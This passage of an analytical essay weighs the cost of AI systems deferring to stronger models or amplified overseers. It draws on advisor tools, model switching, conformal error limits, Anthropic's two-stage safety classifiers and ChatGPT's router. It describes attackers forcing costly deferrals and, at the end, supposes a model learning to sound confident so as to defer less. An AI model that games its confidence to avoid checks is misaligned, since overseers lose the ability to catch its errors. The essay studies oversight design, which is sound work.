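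Allowing up to ten consultations per task instead of four, and using every opportunity, raised success on SWE-bench from 34.0% to 54.7% but lowered it in customer service. In 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on SWE-bench, the main cause was that the executor ignored advice. Human reviewers confirmed that the advice in such cases was relevant and had reached the executor.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats the decision of when to defer as a stopping problem. The agent keeps an estimate of its chance of success and hands over the task when continuing has a higher expected cost than deferring. If the signals it receives are independent given whether it will succeed, the best rule is a time-varying threshold on that estimate. The agent has to learn to make the estimate from earlier tasks with known outcomes, which IDA would often lack.

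### Handing over the whole task

An agent can also let the stronger model take over instead of asking it for advice. Ganz and colleagues tested this in 58,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, switching models at preset points in the first half of the task. The table averages the results over seven switching points and counts only tasks still unfinished at the switch.

| What the stronger model received | Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7: solved | Cost | GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol: solved | Cost |
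|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No switch, cheaper model throughout | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| No switch, stronger model throughout | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Full transcript and edited files | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Cheaper model's summary and edited files | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Original task only | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

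For the Claude models, having Opus continue from Haiku's full transcript cost more than twice as much as using Opus from the start, and solved fewer tasks. Restarting with Opus was cheaper than continuing, even including the cost of Haiku's abandoned work, and solved more tasks if, as Ganz and colleagues assume, a restart succeeds as often as the stronger model alone. For the GPT models, continuing from the full transcript was cheaper than a restart but recovered only 36% of the difference in success between the weaker and stronger models. In both families, the stronger model did better when it was given less of the weaker one's reasoning.

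The opposite switch, from Opus to Haiku, worked better. The pair solved 65.6% of tasks at a cost of $0.51, while Haiku alone solved 54.6% of the same tasks at a cost of $0.41. In this direction, removing the transcript made the results worse. A weaker model seems to benefit from a stronger model's reasoning, and the advisor tool relies on the same effect. However, a weaker model's mistakes can mislead a stronger one.

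Part of the cost of switching models comes from processing the whole transcript again, because, as Martin explains, a cached prompt works only for the model that created it. Martin suggests switching when the agent is about to replace the transcript with a summary, since most of the cache will be lost anyway. Consulting an advisor leaves the executor's cache intact.

Switching can still be worthwhile in short tasks. *Switchcraft* (2026) chooses a model for each turn of a tool-using conversation. Keeping the current model for as long as it seemed adequate cost 7.3% more than choosing each turn, at similar accuracy, even after counting the cost of losing stored text when switching. Choosing a model only once, at the start, saved 19% but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

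Researchers are also trying to convert one model's stored text into a form another model can use. *CacheLink* (2026) reduced the delay when switching models by a factor of up to 7.27 for a shared 32,000-token text. Within the Qwen3.5 family, *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) made conversion about 22 times faster than reprocessing the text, but the receiving model kept only 90–94% of its performance. IDA could avoid this loss because a copy of the same model can reuse the stored text directly if the settings match and its prompt starts with exactly the same text.

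### An advisor compared with an amplified system

Anthropic's advisor is a single stronger model that replies in one call, without breaking the task into subquestions or involving a human overseer. Its advice costs as much as 5 to 17 of the executor's steps in the example above, whereas a consultation with 100 subquestions costs about as much as 310 fast answers by the earlier estimate. If a step costs about as much as a fast answer, that consultation costs more than an entire 80-step task, so shortening the task could not recover the expense. Advice can therefore save money in IDA only if consultations are small or tasks are very long.

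Anthropic has also not shown that the executor was distilled from the advisor. Unlike the copies in an amplified system, the advisor may know facts that the executor never learnt, so the large improvement for Haiku may overstate what amplification would add. But a distilled policy might need help less often, because it has already trained on the amplified system's answers. Anthropic notes that the benefit of advice shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's. Successful distillation in IDA would likewise reduce the benefit of each consultation without lowering its cost.

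## Would a model that defers for safety hand back more?

The deferral rates of 20–40% measured on benchmarks come from systems optimized for high average accuracy. Preventing a disastrous mistake on one input in 10,000 raises average accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so this target puts little weight on catching rare, grave errors.

A system that defers for safety needs a detector for dangerous inputs. Because such inputs are rare, its deferral rate could be far below 20%, but in practice the rate depends mainly on how often the detector flags harmless inputs.

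### The cost of false alarms

Suppose one input in 10,000 needs a consultation. The detector catches 99% of these inputs but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. The deferral rate is then

0.01% × 99% + 99.99% × 5% ≈ 5%

If a consultation costs 100 times as much as a fast answer, deferring about 5% of inputs adds about 500% to the cost. A perfect detector would defer only 0.01% of inputs and add 1%. Nearly all the added cost therefore comes from false alarms, which outnumber true alarms by about 500 to 1.

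With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the deferral rate falls to 0.11% and the overhead to 11%, slightly above a 10% budget. A 1% budget would allow only one false alarm per million harmless inputs.

Consultations may be worth their cost even when most alarms are false. At the earlier price of 2.4 cents for a fast answer, each consultation costs $2.40. With the 5% false-alarm rate, about 0.2% of alarms are real. If a consultation always prevents the mistake, responding to every alarm pays off when a grave mistake does more than about $1,200 of damage. Inputs without an alarm have about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, so consulting on those pays off only when the damage would exceed $2.3 million. Customers may still refuse to pay for consultations if the damage would fall on other people.

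### Setting an error limit in advance

The example assumes that the developer knows how often the detector is wrong. Conformal methods use labelled examples to limit errors without assuming that a model's confidence is accurate. Sun, Wang and colleagues apply such a method to a cascade of three language models in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (November 2026). They limit the share of all questions on which some stage accepts a wrong answer.

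Each stage receives part of the total limit. If a stage accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets 2 of them wrong, its error rate on accepted answers is 20%, but it uses only 2 percentage points of the limit. At most one stage can accept each question, so the stages' contributions add up to the total.

Before release, the developer runs the finished cascade on a fresh set of labelled questions for each stage. If a stage accepts m wrong answers on a set of n questions, it passes when

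(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the stage's limit

The cascade goes into use only if every stage passes. The share of accepted errors, averaged over possible test sets and future questions, then stays within the total limit.

This guarantee assumes the test questions and future questions are exchangeable, meaning they could be swapped without changing the statistics. It doesn't cover fallback answers, which the system gives when no stage is confident enough or when the cascade fails the test. It also counts a wrong answer to a trivia question the same as a fatal medical error. A developer could count only grave errors instead, but someone would have to identify them in the test data.

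The limits that Sun and colleagues met are far too loose for safety. The strictest were 35% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, 30% on school mathematics and 40% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With a 45% limit on MMLU, the cascade cost 1.95 times as much as its smallest model and was right 83.3% of the time. The middle model alone was cheaper and slightly more accurate. The paper reports costs instead of deferral rates, but those costs imply that the smallest model deferred 15% to 57% of questions.

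Stricter limits also require more data. To certify a limit of one error in 10,000, a stage needs at least 9,999 labelled questions with no accepted errors. If each label requires a consultation that costs as much as 310 fast answers, the set costs about as much as 3.1 million fast answers, which is a small expense for a model that will answer billions of questions. If each label takes an hour of an expert's time at $100, the set costs $1 million, and the developer needs a new one whenever the model or its inputs change substantially.

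*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) shows how many questions a related method passes to a larger model. The method asks a small model the same multiple-choice question 16 times. The model might answer A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. The method then discards answers that are too rare, using a cutoff set on labelled questions. If only A remains, the system accepts it, but if B remains too, the question goes to the larger model. A stricter error limit makes the method keep rarer answers, so fewer questions end with a single answer and more go to the larger model.

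With the limit on accepted errors set at 10% per stage, small models from four families deferred on between 1% and 100% of questions across 18 benchmarks. On five of the benchmarks, including the graduate-level science test GPQA-Diamond, all four small models deferred on every question. Even so, the proven limit on accepted errors for two stages is 20%, because the 10% applies to each stage separately.

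The deferral rate can jump to 100% because of questions on which the small model never gives the right answer in 16 tries. If such questions make up more than 10% of the labelled set, the method can meet a 10% limit only by keeping every option, so it never accepts an answer. With a limit of one in 10,000, the same thing happens if they make up more than one in 10,000. Dou and colleagues note that as the limit approaches zero, the cost approaches that of running both models on every question.

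Asking 16 times also adds 1,500% to the cost of a single fast answer, before any question reaches the larger model. When Sun and colleagues ran a three-stage version on MMLU, it cost 34.6 times as much as one answer from the smallest model and was right 85% of the time.

### Safety filters with two stages

Anthropic has tested a two-stage safety system on live traffic, and the results resemble the false-alarm example. The system looks for attempts to obtain dangerous information, particularly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity, screens every exchange. A separate language model then examines the suspicious ones more closely.

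*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports results from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The first-stage probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal, or about one in 110 of those escalated. An earlier version, which used a small language model as its first stage, passed on about 10%.

Yet Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. If passing on 5.5% of traffic adds 1%, each second-stage check uses about a fifth as much compute as the answer it checks. An amplified system has to answer the question, not just classify the exchange. If that took 310 times as much compute as the model's own answer, passing on the same 5.5% would add about 1,700%.

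Anthropic also says the first stage's many false alarms are acceptable because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of an immediate refusal, so most users never notice them. IDA could use the same arrangement and consult the amplified system only on inputs the second stage flags. If the second stage flagged 0.05% of inputs, consultations at a cost ratio of 310 would add 15.5% to the cost of running the distilled model.

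That estimate is probably optimistic for IDA. Anthropic trained its classifiers on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. A distilled policy may also make mistakes that nobody has thought to describe, and a detector for those would probably raise more false alarms while catching the same share.

### What pushes the rate up after release

A deferral rate measured before release may not last, because amplification brings questions that developers cannot sample in advance, as Christiano accepts. Even a small share of unfamiliar inputs can then account for most of the added cost. Suppose the detector flags 0.1% of familiar inputs and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar inputs grow from 0.1% of traffic to 5%, the deferral rate rises from 0.12% to 1.1%. At a cost ratio of 100, the overhead rises from 12% to 110%.

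The conformal guarantees also stop applying when the inputs change, because the old test questions no longer represent the new inputs. Dou and colleagues recommend recalibrating during use, which requires new labels. A developer who sees the deferral rate rise at least knows that something has changed. But if the detector misses the model's mistakes on the new inputs, the rate can stay low while errors increase.

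Attackers can also write inputs that force a cascade to call its expensive model. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, May 2026) found that such inputs could raise token costs by up to 148.9% and running time by up to 108.9%. The damage could be greater in IDA because its cost ratio is probably much higher. A system that normally defers 0.1% of inputs at a cost ratio of 100 has an overhead of 10%. If attackers send 1% of all inputs and force a deferral each time, the overhead rises to about 110%.

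Charging users for each consultation would make attackers pay for the extra work. Under a flat subscription, the developer pays and ultimately passes the cost on to other customers. Charging alone would not solve the problem if the consultations involve people, because the consultations attackers force would also delay everyone else's.

### ChatGPT's automatic switching

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows that users may object to the delay even when someone else pays for the computation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5, launched in August 2025, as a "single auto-switching system", in which a router chose between a fast model and one that reasons before it answers.

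In September 2025, OpenAI also began testing the router as a safety measure. The router could send individual messages on sensitive and emotional topics to a reasoning model, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (reproduced in Willison, 2025). On October 3, OpenAI announced that further training had made the fast model as good as the reasoning model at handling signs of acute distress. It began sending those conversations to the fast model instead, so that people would get help sooner.

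OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for the free and low-cost Go plans on December 11, 2025, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. A news summary, *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), says that the router raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day because they preferred quick answers to better ones. The 7% may count users rather than messages, so it may not be a deferral rate.

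Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. OpenAI made it an optional setting in March 2026, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). AI Toolbox, a third-party guide, says the fast option stopped switching automatically on the Plus and Pro plans on September 14. Users now choose how much the model thinks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, although ChatGPT Business still has a setting for automatic extra thinking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* do not show automatic switching returning between late September and November 30, 2026.

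Since October, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while still thinking, which makes the wait less noticeable. This would not help a system that defers for safety, because it has to finish consulting before it gives advice or takes an action that could do harm.

Leaving the choice to users works reasonably well for quality, since they can judge whether an answer is worth waiting for. It works less well for safety, because a user may not recognise a dangerous input, and someone trying to cause harm has no reason to choose the slower check.

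### What the remedies cost

Developers can reduce the cost of deferral in several ways, but some of these let through a larger share of the dangerous inputs. The table uses the false-alarm example, in which 100 of every million inputs are dangerous and a consultation costs as much as 100 fast answers. The middle stage costs as much as one fast answer, catches 99% of the dangerous inputs it receives and wrongly passes on 1% of the harmless ones.

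| System | Inputs that reach the slow system | Overhead | Dangerous inputs missed, out of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector with 5% false alarms | 5% | 500% | 1 |
| The same detector, with consultations capped at 0.1% of inputs | 0.1% | 10% | 98 |
| The same detector, followed by a middle stage | 0.06% | 11% | 2 |
| Better detector, with 0.1% false alarms | 0.11% | 11% | 1 |

A cap on consultations, like the one developers can set for Anthropic's advisor tool, controls cost most firmly, but it is also the most dangerous remedy if the model answers the remaining inputs alone. In the table, the system can respond to only one alarm in 50, which it picks at random. It would catch more of the dangerous inputs if it responded to the most suspicious ones first. Making the detector less sensitive also reduces consultations, but it misses more of the dangerous inputs.

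ChatGPT's usage limits work in a similar way. When subscribers to the $200 plan reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, OpenAI switches them to a less capable model, which is a reasonable compromise for ordinary work. For dangerous inputs, a system could refuse or wait once it reaches the cap, but it would then turn away many harmless requests too.

A middle stage that uses little compute removes most of the false alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this approach to a 2001 object-detection system, whose first layer used little compute and quickly rejected most of the images that did not contain the object. In the table, the middle stage cuts the overhead from 500% to 11% but raises the number of misses from one to two. The saving would be smaller if both stages tended to raise false alarms on the same inputs.

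A better detector, meaning one that raises fewer false alarms at the same catch rate, is the only remedy in the table that cuts the cost without missing more dangerous inputs. Making the detector cheaper to run is a separate improvement, and Anthropic has made progress on it. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of answering, while Anthropic's best method for reusing the main model's computation added only the cost of running one layer.

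Developers would also have trouble proving that a detector is better. They could roughly measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with a few thousand harmless inputs. To measure the catch rate, they need dangerous inputs, and a random sample of a million inputs contains only about 100. Finding those 100 by consulting the amplified system on the whole sample would take as much compute as 100 million fast answers. Developers could write dangerous examples themselves, but these might not resemble the ones that matter in use.

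Further distillation can reduce both cost and risk. The developer trains the fast model on the slow system's answers to deferred inputs until the fast model can handle similar inputs alone. OpenAI's change to conversations about distress followed this pattern, although OpenAI did not say whether the fast model had learnt from the reasoning model's answers. The method works best when the same kinds of input recur.

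The model could learn to sound sure without becoming more accurate, which would lower its deferral rate and leave more errors unchecked. Random checks would reveal this only slowly. If further training suppressed half of the real alarms in the example, about one unflagged input in 20,000 would be dangerous. Checking one answer in 10,000 would add 1% to the cost, and the developer would find the first such input after about 200 million answers on average.
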